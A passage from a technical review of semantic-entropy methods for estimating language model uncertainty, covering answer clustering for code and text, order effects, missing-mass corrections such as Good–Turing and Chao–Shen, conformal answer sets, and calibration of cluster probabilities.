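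The entropy is then zero whether or not the programs work, so semantic entropy was almost useless for predicting which ones would fail. Its AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was between 0.47 and 0.58 on SQL. On Python, it was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models and 0.74 for the fifth.

The NLI model's scores still contained some information, but it was lost in the yes-or-no decisions that clustering requires. Bouchard and colleagues also tested a method without clusters, which averaged the probability that a program did not contradict the others. Its AUROC was about 0.7 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

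Their remedy is to compare what the programs do. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads two programs and judges whether they would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. It does not run them. Entropy over the resulting clusters predicted failures better on all three languages, though the gain was smaller on Java:

| Language | AUROC with NLI clusters | AUROC with judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|
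| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |

On Java, a measure of how similar the programs look in structure, CodeBLEU, did about as well as the judge, with 0.66 to 0.69.

Bouchard and colleagues then checked the judge's verdicts by running the programs from the most and least accurate of the five models on each language, using 444 of the Python problems and all of the SQL ones. Wrong merges were rare. On Python, about 96% of the clusters with two or more programs contained only programs with identical outputs. On SQL, the figures were 97% and 93%, but this check was weaker because it counted any two wrong queries as agreeing, even if they were wrong in different ways.

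Splitting was more common. Among Python programs with identical outputs, 10% to 18% fell outside the largest cluster for that output. Among correct SQL queries, 42% to 45% fell outside the largest cluster of correct queries. These figures are upper limits on wrongful splitting, since two programs can agree on every test and still differ on other inputs.

Bouchard and colleagues consider splitting the less harmful mistake because it overstates uncertainty, and note that the AUROC stays high despite it. This is reasonable for someone deciding which programs to check first, but it doesn't make the cluster shares trustworthy as probabilities. If all eleven SQL queries are correct but 45% fall outside the largest cluster, that cluster's share is only about 0.55.

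The judge's instructions also affect how finely it separates answers. The Python instructions define equivalent programs as those with the same outputs for the same inputs, but allow minor variations in how programs handle edge cases. Two programs that differ only on an empty list could therefore count as the same, even though a test on the empty list would pass one and fail the other. The SQL instructions require identical results on every possible database, including the order of the columns. This stricter rule may partly explain the higher splitting rate.

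When good tests and a safe place to run code are available, Bouchard and colleagues prefer running every program and grouping those with identical outputs. The groups don't depend on a judge's opinion or on the order of the programs, but programs that differ only on untested inputs will still be grouped together. No procedure can avoid every mistake, because no algorithm can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave identically.

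### Why the order of the answers can matter

Greedy clustering compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster. Suppose a judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C, as in the earlier example where "1889" matched both "March 1889" and "May 1889". If a model gives each answer once, the entropy is zero when B comes first, because A and C both join its cluster. When A or C comes first, the other starts a second cluster and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

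Two of the six possible orders start with B, so the average entropy over all orders is 0.42 nats. Only the order of the model's three answers changed. The order also determines whether B counts towards the probability of A or of C.

A perfect test of bidirectional entailment would avoid this problem, because if A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. The problem arises when the judge makes mistakes or when the test isn't transitive. The loosened entailment test, a 10% margin for numbers and a similarity threshold are all non-transitive.

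Bouchard and colleagues measured the effect for program code. They took 100 problems for each of two models, in both Python and SQL, and repeated the clustering ten times, each with the samples in a different random order. The AUROC of their entropy score varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between repetitions. A simpler score, the share of samples that the judge considers equivalent to the original program, varied by 0.02 to 0.06, even though it uses no clusters and so can't depend on the order. Most of the variation may therefore come from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair. But an AUROC over 100 problems reveals little about any single problem, where the entropy can still change from zero to 0.64.

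The evaluator can remove the dependence on order in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to compare all pairs of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers, and then join any answers connected by a chain of matches. A, B and C always form one cluster under this rule, but a long chain can join answers that have little in common. Requiring every pair within a cluster to match prevents this, but B could then belong with either A or C, so the evaluator needs another rule to break the tie.

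Averaging the entropy over many random orders gives a stable number, 0.42 in the example, but doesn't produce a single list of answers with probabilities. When answers have a short standard form, labeling each one separately is simplest, because its label then can't depend on the other answers.

### How accurate are the clusters?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their method against 300 generations they had labelled by hand. The NLI model was 92.7% accurate on one of their two sets of questions and 95.5% accurate on the other. This is good for a single judgement, but clustering the answers to one question can take many. When ten answers all mean the same thing, the algorithm must make nine correct comparisons in a row. If errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 51% of the time at 92.7% accuracy, and 66% of the time at 95.5%. In practice, errors probably concentrate on a few difficult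 questions, which would leave more of the others without mistakes.

McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test. They used 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a continent, and collected 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person sorted the responses by meaning, and McCabe and colleagues compared the result with the clusters from several methods. They used three measures:

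- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of responses on which the method and the person agree, either that the two are the same answer or that they are different.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs that somebody put together. It multiplies the share of the method's pairs that the person also put together by the share of the person's pairs that the method kept together, and takes the square root. Merging lowers the first share and splitting lowers the second.
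- Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

Pairwise agreement can be misleading, so the second and third measures are also needed. If 100 responses fall into ten equal groups, a method that puts every response in its own cluster still matches the person's grouping on 91% of pairs.

These are the results for the questions on which the person found more than one answer among the responses:

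| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by an NLI model without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The embedding method groups answers that lie within a given radius of each other. As the radius grows, the method merges more answers and its agreement with the person falls steeply. With a small radius, embeddings do about as well as entailment, but the evaluator needs some labelled answers to find a suitable radius.

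At their best, all three approaches get about one pair in six wrong, which is clearly worse than the error rates Kuhn and colleagues found. The difference is plausible, since questions with many correct answers offer more ways to go wrong. But only one person sorted the responses, so we can't tell from the test how often two people would have disagreed.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that a DeBERTa NLI model clustered answers with about 94% accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 questions from Llama-3.1-8B and clustered them with the NLI model. Claude 4.5 then checked whether each cluster contained only one meaning and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its verdicts by hand. Readers may come across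 the claim that language model judges group answers with about 94% accuracy. The figure appears to come from this audit, which didn't measure Claude's accuracy.

The number has limits even as a result about NLI models. Lamb and colleagues reviewed Claude's verdicts instead of labelling the answers independently, so they may have missed the same mistakes Claude did. The questions also called for short factual answers, which are among the easiest to group. In a related check on TriviaQA, they marked answers right or wrong both by entailment with the reference answer and by the usual word-matching rules. The two methods agreed on 91% of answers, but the comparison doesn't show which was right about the rest.

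Most of the errors in the audit involved refusals. The NLI model put different ways of saying "I don't know" into separate clusters, especially when they were long. This raises the entropy on questions that the language model can't answer, which may help an evaluator who only wants a warning sign. But the clustering is still wrong, because the language model is consistently declining to answer.

The remedy is to identify refusals first and treat them as one class. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) instead remove refusals and cut-off responses, then divide by the number of answers that remain. If a model declines to answer twelve times out of sixteen and says "Paris" the other four times, removing the refusals raises its confidence in Paris from 0.25 to 1.

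Matta and colleagues group answers with a language model judge. They repeated their tests on nine more models with the same judge and argue that this rules out judge bias as an explanation for their results. But a judge that tends to split long answers would do so for every model. Testing for this bias requires a second judge or human labels.

For a new set of questions, the most useful check is to have two people judge whether the answers in a random sample of pairs mean the same thing, without seeing how the method grouped them. They need to agree beforehand on whether answers with different levels of detail can match, or they will disagree about cases like "1998" and "1 October 1998". The evaluator should then report how many pairs with the same meaning the method split and how many with different meanings it merged, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the entropy is likely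 to be too high or too low.

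## What about answers that were never sampled?

Clustering can list only the answer classes that appear in the sample. Ten samples give at most ten clusters, however many answers the model could produce, so the list may be incomplete. The missing mass is the total probability of the classes that did not appear. In the Paris example, London has a probability of 0.1, so a sample without it has a missing mass of 0.1.

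The sample gives an evaluator only indirect evidence of the missing mass. If ten samples all mean Paris, an eleventh probably will too, but if they give ten different answers, the eleventh will probably be new.

### Why the plug-in entropy is too low

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because missing classes add nothing to the sum, and random variation lowers the result even when every class appears. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. A sample that splits six to four gives an estimate of 0.67, and one that splits seven to three gives 0.61. No split gives more than 0.69, so the errors can't cancel out. Entropy is a concave function, so the estimate is also too low on average for any other distribution.

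The plug-in estimate also cannot exceed ln n for n samples, which is 2.30 nats for ten samples. This limit holds even for a model that chooses evenly among 1,000 answers, whose entropy is 6.91 nats.

Wu and Yang (2016), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, give the standard approximation for the size of the error. If there are S classes with non-zero probability and n is large, then

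average plug-in entropy ≈ true entropy − (S − 1)/(2n)

For the Paris example with ten samples, the predicted shortfall is 1/20 = 0.05 nats. The true entropy is 0.33 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.27, so the approximation is close. The Miller–Madow correction adds this shortfall back, using the number of observed clusters in place of S, so it is easy to calculate but ignores clusters that were never sampled. The approximation also fails when there are many rare clusters. For 100 equally likely answers and ten samples, it predicts a shortfall of 4.95 nats, more than the true entropy of 4.61.

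Wu and Yang's main result concerns the worst case over all distributions on S classes. The plug-in estimate needs a number of samples proportional to S to be reliable, while the best possible estimator needs a number proportional to S/ln S, the rate given earlier for finite sets. For 1,000 classes, S/ln S is about a seventh of S. These results leave out constant factors, so they don't give an exact sample size, but they suggest that ten samples are far too few for a question with hundreds of plausible answers.

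Estimating the distribution itself also takes a number of samples proportional to S, so entropy is easier to estimate. A correction can bring the entropy estimate closer to the true value without identifying the missing answers or their probabilities. It therefore can't correct a score such as total variation, which depends on the individual probabilities.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The best-known estimate of the missing mass comes from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of singletons, f₁, which are clusters that contain only one answer:

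missing mass ≈ f₁/n

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. There are two singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10 = 0.2.

The derivation of the formula starts with a class of probability p, which is absent from n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ over all classes. The same class appears exactly once in n + 1 samples with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected number of singletons in n + 1 samples is n + 1 times the expected missing mass after n samples. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) credits this identity to Good and Turing. Intuitively, if an evaluator draws eleven answers and sets one aside at random, none of the other ten belongs to its class exactly when it is a singleton.

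Ten samples therefore estimate the missing mass after nine, which is on average slightly larger than the missing mass after ten. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports that this bias is at most 1/n. Random error can be much larger. For the least favourable distributions, the mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n, which for ten samples means a typical error of about 0.25.

The estimate is right on average, or nearly so, but usually wrong for any single question. In the Paris example, if London appears once in ten samples, the estimate is 0.1 although no probability is missing. If London never appears, the estimate is zero although 0.1 is missing. About three quarters of all sets of ten samples fall into one of these two cases.

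Research on why language models make things up also uses singletons, but there they are facts that appear once in the training text instead of answers that were sampled once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its initial training.

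### The Chao–Shen correction

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch. Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a correction for this purpose in 2003, and McCabe and colleagues apply it to language models. The correction first multiplies every observed share by the estimated coverage, which is one minus the missing mass. It then divides each class's entropy term by the chance that a class of that size would appear in the sample:

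qᵢ = (1 − f₁/n) × (share of cluster i)

H ≈ −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ)

The division allows for the missing classes. A class with a probability of 0.08 appears in only 57% of sets of ten samples. Each such class in the sample therefore stands for about 1.8 classes of that size, including those the sample missed. Here is the calculation for the clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1:

| Answers in cluster | Share | Adjusted share q | −q ln q | Chance of appearing | Corrected term |
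|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The corrected terms add up to 1.42 nats, compared with 1.09 for the plug-in estimate.

The formula fails when all ten answers differ in meaning. Each cluster then contains one answer, so the estimated missing mass is 1, every adjusted share is zero, and each term becomes zero divided by zero. A correction is most needed in this case, because ten different answers are the strongest sign that other answers are missing.

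Correcting the bias can also make the estimate less stable. Over all sets of ten samples in the Paris example, the Chao–Shen estimate averages 0.35 nats, closer to the true 0.33 than the plug-in average of 0.27, but its typical error is larger (0.26 versus 0.22 nats). The estimate is 0.53 for a set with nine Paris answers and one London answer, and still zero for a set with no London answers.

The correction helps more when there are many classes. McCabe and Huang simulated ten draws from distributions of eight shapes. With 20 to 50 classes, the typical error ranged across shapes from 0.81 to 1.39 for the plug-in estimate and from 0.57 to 0.74 for the Chao–Shen estimate. With two to ten classes, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.37 for the plug-in estimate and from 0.25 to 0.33 for Chao–Shen.

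### How many classes are missing?

The missing mass is a probability, not a number of answers. McCabe and colleagues convert one into the other by dividing the number of observed clusters, k, by the estimated coverage:

number of classes ≈ k/(1 − f₁/n)

For the clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, dividing the 4 observed classes by their estimated total probability of 0.8 gives 5 classes, so one is missing. The formula assumes that the missing classes are as probable, on average, as the observed ones. The observed classes average 0.2 each, so one more class of that size accounts for the remaining 0.2.

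Missing classes usually have probabilities below 0.2. Ten samples would miss a class with a probability of 0.2 only 11% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.01 about 90% of the time. If the missing 0.2 were split evenly among twenty classes, there would be 24 classes in total instead of 5. With the observed classes at their adjusted shares, the true entropy would be 1.97 nats instead of 1.37. The Chao–Shen estimate would be 1.42 in both cases because it depends only on the sample.

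McCabe and Huang's own method, SENECA, starts with a guess at the number of missing classes and then estimates the missing mass, m. It divides m equally among the missing classes and the remaining 1 − m among the observed clusters in proportion to their shares. It then calculates the average missing mass that a fresh sample from this distribution would have, and adjusts m until it equals that average. For the clusters above, m is 0.13 if one class is missing and 0.48 if twenty are, but the final entropy only rises from 1.41 to 1.47 nats. SENECA had the lowest typical error in all the simulations with 20 to 50 classes, between 0.49 and 0.60, but it still assumes that the missing classes are equally likely.

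Another approach uses information from other questions. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, count how many meanings a model produces for each question in a small training set. For a new question, they use these counts as a prior over the number of meanings, rule out any number smaller than the number already seen, and average the entropy over the remaining numbers. The estimate can therefore be positive even if all the samples agree. The method detected wrong answers as well as earlier semantic entropy methods did, with 59% as many samples. The prior is less reliable when the new question differs from the training questions.

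Where token probabilities are available, Ciosek and colleagues also use them to set a minimum probability for each class. The probability of the answer Paris must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings that express it. Similarly, the missing mass can't exceed one minus the total probability of all the distinct strings in the sample. If the sample contains "Paris" and "It's Paris", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the missing mass is at most 0.1. This limit is very useful for short answers, but for long ones the sampled strings usually have a tiny total probability, so the limit is close to 1.

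### Tests on language models

McCabe and colleagues wanted an estimate that also works when all the answers differ, so they combined the class count above with a second count, computed from the entailment scores between answers without clustering them.

This second count treats the sampled answers as points in a network. The strength of the link between two answers is the average of the two entailment probabilities, one for each direction. If W is the table of link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix with the row totals of W, the normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). With λᵢ as the eigenvalues of L, the count is

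eigenvalue count = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

If the answers form groups with links of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all the others are 1, so the count equals the number of groups. Partial links give values in between. For two answers with a link of strength w, and a link of 1 from each answer to itself, the count is 2/(1 + w). The count is 1 if the answers fully entail each other (w = 1), 2 if they are unrelated (w = 0), and 1.33 if w = 0.5.

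The combined estimator takes the larger of the two class counts, or the eigenvalue count alone if all the answers differ. It then uses k divided by this number as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

McCabe and colleagues tested it on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer per question. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, and POTATO is the set of 131 questions with several correct answers from their clustering test. They compared each ten-sample estimate with the semantic entropy from 100 samples. The table gives the range of mean squared errors over the five models:

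| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The combined estimator had the lowest error for all twenty pairings of model and question set. The improvement was largest on BioASQ, where the typical error fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 nats to between 0.8 and 0.9. Even so, an error of 0.8 nats is more than the entropy of a model evenly split between two answers.

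The 100-sample reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it is probably below the true entropy for questions with many rare answers. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth sample, each further group of ten adds little new information. This is reasonable evidence for typical questions, but each group would also add little if there were a long tail of very rare answers.

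The combined estimator sometimes overestimates the entropy. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B almost always gave the same answer but produced a second, very rare one within the first ten samples. The reference entropy was below 0.05 nats, and the corrected estimate was at least about ten times larger. Every method based on singletons carries this risk, because a single odd answer in ten samples looks the same whether its true probability is 10% or 0.5%.

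The eigenvalue count only partly fixes the case in which all ten answers differ. It can't exceed the number of samples, so it adds no unseen classes to the ten observed. The entropy estimate still rises above the plug-in value of 2.30 nats, because the formula divides each class's term by the chance that the class appears in the sample. The result is about 3.5 nats, the entropy of roughly 34 equally likely answers, even if the model could give thousands.

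Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, compared estimates of the number of classes with the number of clusters in 100 samples. With ten samples, counting the clusters was off by 3.65 classes on average, the Good–Turing count by 3.30, the combined count by 3.06, and their own refinement of the combined count by 3.01. All of these corrections recover only a small part of the missing classes.

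A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect wrong answers better. In Pan and colleagues' tests with five samples, the corrected score detected them better than plug-in entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.694 against 0.671. With ten samples, plug-in entropy did better, at 0.705 against 0.694. These differences deserve little weight, because the same results list discrete semantic entropy separately at 0.649, even though Pan and colleagues define it as the same calculation as plug-in entropy.

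### Wrong clusters and false singletons

All these corrections treat the clusters as correct. McCabe and colleagues kept the clusters fixed in their tests, so the 100-sample reference contains the same kinds of clustering mistakes as the ten-sample estimates.

The corrections are especially sensitive to such mistakes because a wrongly separated answer usually becomes a singleton, and the corrections use singletons as evidence that the sample missed other answers. Suppose ten answers all mean Paris, but the judge puts one long answer in its own cluster. The plug-in entropy rises from zero to 0.33 nats, and the Chao–Shen estimate rises from zero to 0.53.

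The next table shows the effect of one mistake on the earlier example. In the second row, the judge splits one answer from the cluster of six. In the third, it merges the two singletons.

| Clusters | Missing mass | Good–Turing class count | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 (correct) | 0.2 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.03 |

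A single wrong split adds about two classes to the estimate, and a single wrong merge removes all evidence of a missing class. NLI models most often wrongly separate long answers and unusual refusals, so these are likely to become false singletons. An evaluator should therefore check the singletons by hand or with a second judge before applying a correction. Each question has at most ten singletons, and usually far fewer.

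### Answer sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of estimating the entropy of the missing answers. Suppose an evaluator has 99 questions with known answers. For each one, the evaluator records a score that is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, such as one minus that probability. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over questions and doesn't apply to each question separately.

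Every answer to a multiple-choice question has a score, but the correct answer to a free-form question may not be in the sample, and then no threshold can put it in the set. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that sets of sampled answers can reach the target only if the target is below the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the samples.

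Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, solve this by adding a label called "Everything Else" for all the answers that were not sampled. A sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, and Everything Else scores two minus the estimated missing mass. Everything Else therefore never ranks ahead of a sampled answer, and enters the set only when the estimated missing mass is high enough. With a threshold of 1.7, for example, it enters when the Good–Turing estimate of that mass is at least 0.3. Because every possible answer is either in the sample or covered by the label, the guarantee holds for any target.

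The method also sets how many samples to draw for each question. One more sample lowers the expected missing mass by Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ. Noorani and colleagues estimate this reduction as 2f₂/n², where f₂ is the number of clusters with exactly two answers. For the clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/100 = 0.02. The method draws more samples for questions where another draw is likely to reduce the missing mass substantially.

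A set that contains Everything Else is always right but gives the user very little information, so the aim is to use the label rarely. On 300 arithmetic word problems with a target of 95%, the method included it in 16% of sets. Two earlier methods, to which Noorani and colleagues added the same label, included it in 61% and 70% of sets with the same average number of samples. On date problems with a target of 70%, the advantage was smaller. The method included the label in 25% of sets, compared with 32% and 51% for the earlier methods.

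In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) measures how often the right answer is missing from the samples. Matchability is the share of questions whose reference answer matches at least one sampled cluster. Azizi drew 50 answers per question, ten for each of five rewordings, from three open models on six question sets. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, matchability was only 21% to 37%. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of questions, but without a fallback label, only two of the eighteen pairings of model and question set reached that target. In sixteen of the pairings, coverage exactly equaled matchability, so the prediction sets contained the right answer whenever any sample did. Across all six question sets, matchability was only slightly higher for Qwen3-32B (66%) than for the smaller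 Qwen3-8B (61%).

Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear. Average coverage was 74% on the questions it selected, compared with 65% overall. The classifier identifies easier questions but doesn't recover missing answers.

In Azizi's tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass was a poor guide to whether the right answer had been sampled. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, while a trained detector reached 0.78. The missing mass covers only what else the model might say, which may not include the right answer. If a model answers "Lyon" every time someone asks for the capital of France, the estimated missing mass is zero even though the right answer was never sampled. Noorani and colleagues derive their scores by assuming that the model's distribution matches the true one. The usefulness of their sets depends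 on this assumption, but their coverage guarantee doesn't, because it comes from questions with known answers.

In Azizi's comparison, 85% of the sets contained the fallback label with the scores of Noorani and colleagues, versus 46% with the trained detector. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Noorani and colleagues' method, which also sets the number of samples and is designed for samples from one prompt instead of five rewordings. Azizi recommends reporting how often the set contains the right answer, both with and without counting the fallback label as correct, and how often the label appears.

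## Do cluster probabilities show whether an answer is correct?

A cluster's probability describes how likely a model is to give an answer with that meaning, so evaluators have to test separately whether it predicts correctness. A ranking test checks whether wrong answers tend to get scores that indicate more uncertainty than right answers do, and researchers usually report the result as an AUROC. A calibration test checks whether answers with a cluster probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Evaluators can apply both tests to the largest cluster's share of the samples, but only the ranking test to semantic entropy, because it isn't a probability.

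A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and its largest cluster has a share of 0.95 on every question it gets right and 0.85 on every question it gets wrong. The AUROC is 1, because a cut-off of 0.9 separates the two groups. But the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.45, mostly because the answers with a share of 0.85 are never right. Conversely, using the model's overall accuracy as the score for every answer gives an ECE of zero but doesn't rank the answers.

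Matta and colleagues point out that calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and a model whose confidence is always 0.7 gets 90% of the history and 50% of the chemistry right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole test, even though it is badly underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry.

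### Are uncertain answers more often wrong?

The best-known evidence on ranking comes from the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. They tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, drawing ten sentence-length answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the thirty pairings of model and question set.

Entropy over strings averaged 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own answer alongside alternatives and takes the probability that the next token is "True", averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states averaged 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

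The models in that test (Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral) are now old, and later results vary much more, partly because of the length of the answers. Raveendran and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, which leaves fewer differences in wording for clustering to remove. For one model, semantic entropy beat string entropy by only 0.01 to 0.03 on four of five question sets, which is within the margins of error. The gap was large on the fifth set, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, where semantic entropy scored 0.842 and string entropy 0.678. P(True) did worse than semantic entropy on all five sets.

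*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports less favourable results. For one model on eight question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.525 to 0.767, and length-normalised string entropy did better on five of them. Of those five gaps, only the one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was clearly larger than the margins of error. Semantic entropy scored 0.525 on that set, and string entropy scored 0.668.

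On the same problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.871 for cluster entropy. They used a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also clustered only the extracted final answers, which keeps solutions that reach the same total by different routes in one cluster. This may explain much of the difference.

Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a high AUROC can be misleading. On an artificial arithmetic test, cluster entropy predicted errors well, but a rule that multiplies the number of digits by the number of operations in the question did almost exactly as well without using a model. On GSM8K, though, entropy predicted errors much better than a similar measure of difficulty, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. Without such a comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether the samples show anything more than how hard the question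 is.

Matta and colleagues tested a newer reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA. They sampled sixteen responses to each question, removed refusals, and used the share of the remaining responses that agreed with an answer as the confidence in that answer. This measure had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for asking the model to state a probability and 0.596 for a simple version of P(True). Both of these methods scored low because they were close to certainty on nearly every answer. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested that P(True) might catch up as models became more capable. It did not do so here, although the version Farquhar and colleagues used also showed the model alternative answers.

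Methods can also disagree about which questions are uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used Qwen2.5-32B to list the most uncertain tenth of a set of science questions, once by semantic entropy and once by P(True). Of the questions on at least one list, 8% were on both. Each list therefore shared about 15% of its questions with the other, when two random lists would share 10%. A user checking the riskiest answers by hand would check mostly different ones depending on the method.

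### Calibration over answer classes

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 calibration tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They treated the most common class among fifty samples as the model's answer, and the fraction of samples in that class as the model's confidence.

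They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. They also varied whether the model answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematical problems, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, whether they replied with a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary a lot on the questions it tends to get wrong.

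Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the kind of further training matters. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, was much less well calibrated.

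Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematical problems, and base models became underconfident. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40% of its attempts at each problem, and the mistakes lead to many different answers. The correct answer then has a share of only about 0.6, but it is still the most common answer to nearly every problem. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K. Instruct models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

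Nothing in the training of a base model mentions answer classes, so its calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues propose this one:

1. Training on text minimises the log loss of the next token, and so of whole answers.
2. Suppose a model gives its top answer class a probability of 0.7 on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. If it lowered the class's probability to 0.6 and raised all the others in proportion, its average log loss on these questions would fall by about 0.02 nats. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore both leave room for a lower loss.
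3. Training should find such an improvement if it is easy to learn.
4. The model produces an answer one token at a time, so it has to make the adjustment from the first token onwards. This is easy only if its internal state at that point already predicts how likely each answer is.

A model can meet the last condition when it names a capital city, but it usually can't when it starts a long calculation, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. The argument also doesn't apply to preference training, because that doesn't minimise log loss.

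Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the link in step 2, that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They prove weaker versions of the remaining steps and rely on experiments. In one experiment, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the explanation, though the evidence covers only one model family and one set of problems.

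The finding also covers only the top class. A model could correctly give its top answer a probability of 0.7 but divide the other 0.3 wrongly among the remaining answers, which would distort its Brier loss. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration over all classes is too much to expect when there are many. They also do not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the reference answers differ from what people often write.

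### Measuring confidence on fresh samples

Commercial chatbots don't meet the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration. Wang and colleagues tested five of these chatbots with Sem-ECE, which picks an answer from one batch of samples and measures that answer's share of another. Using a separate batch removes the upward bias, but the measured share can be too low.

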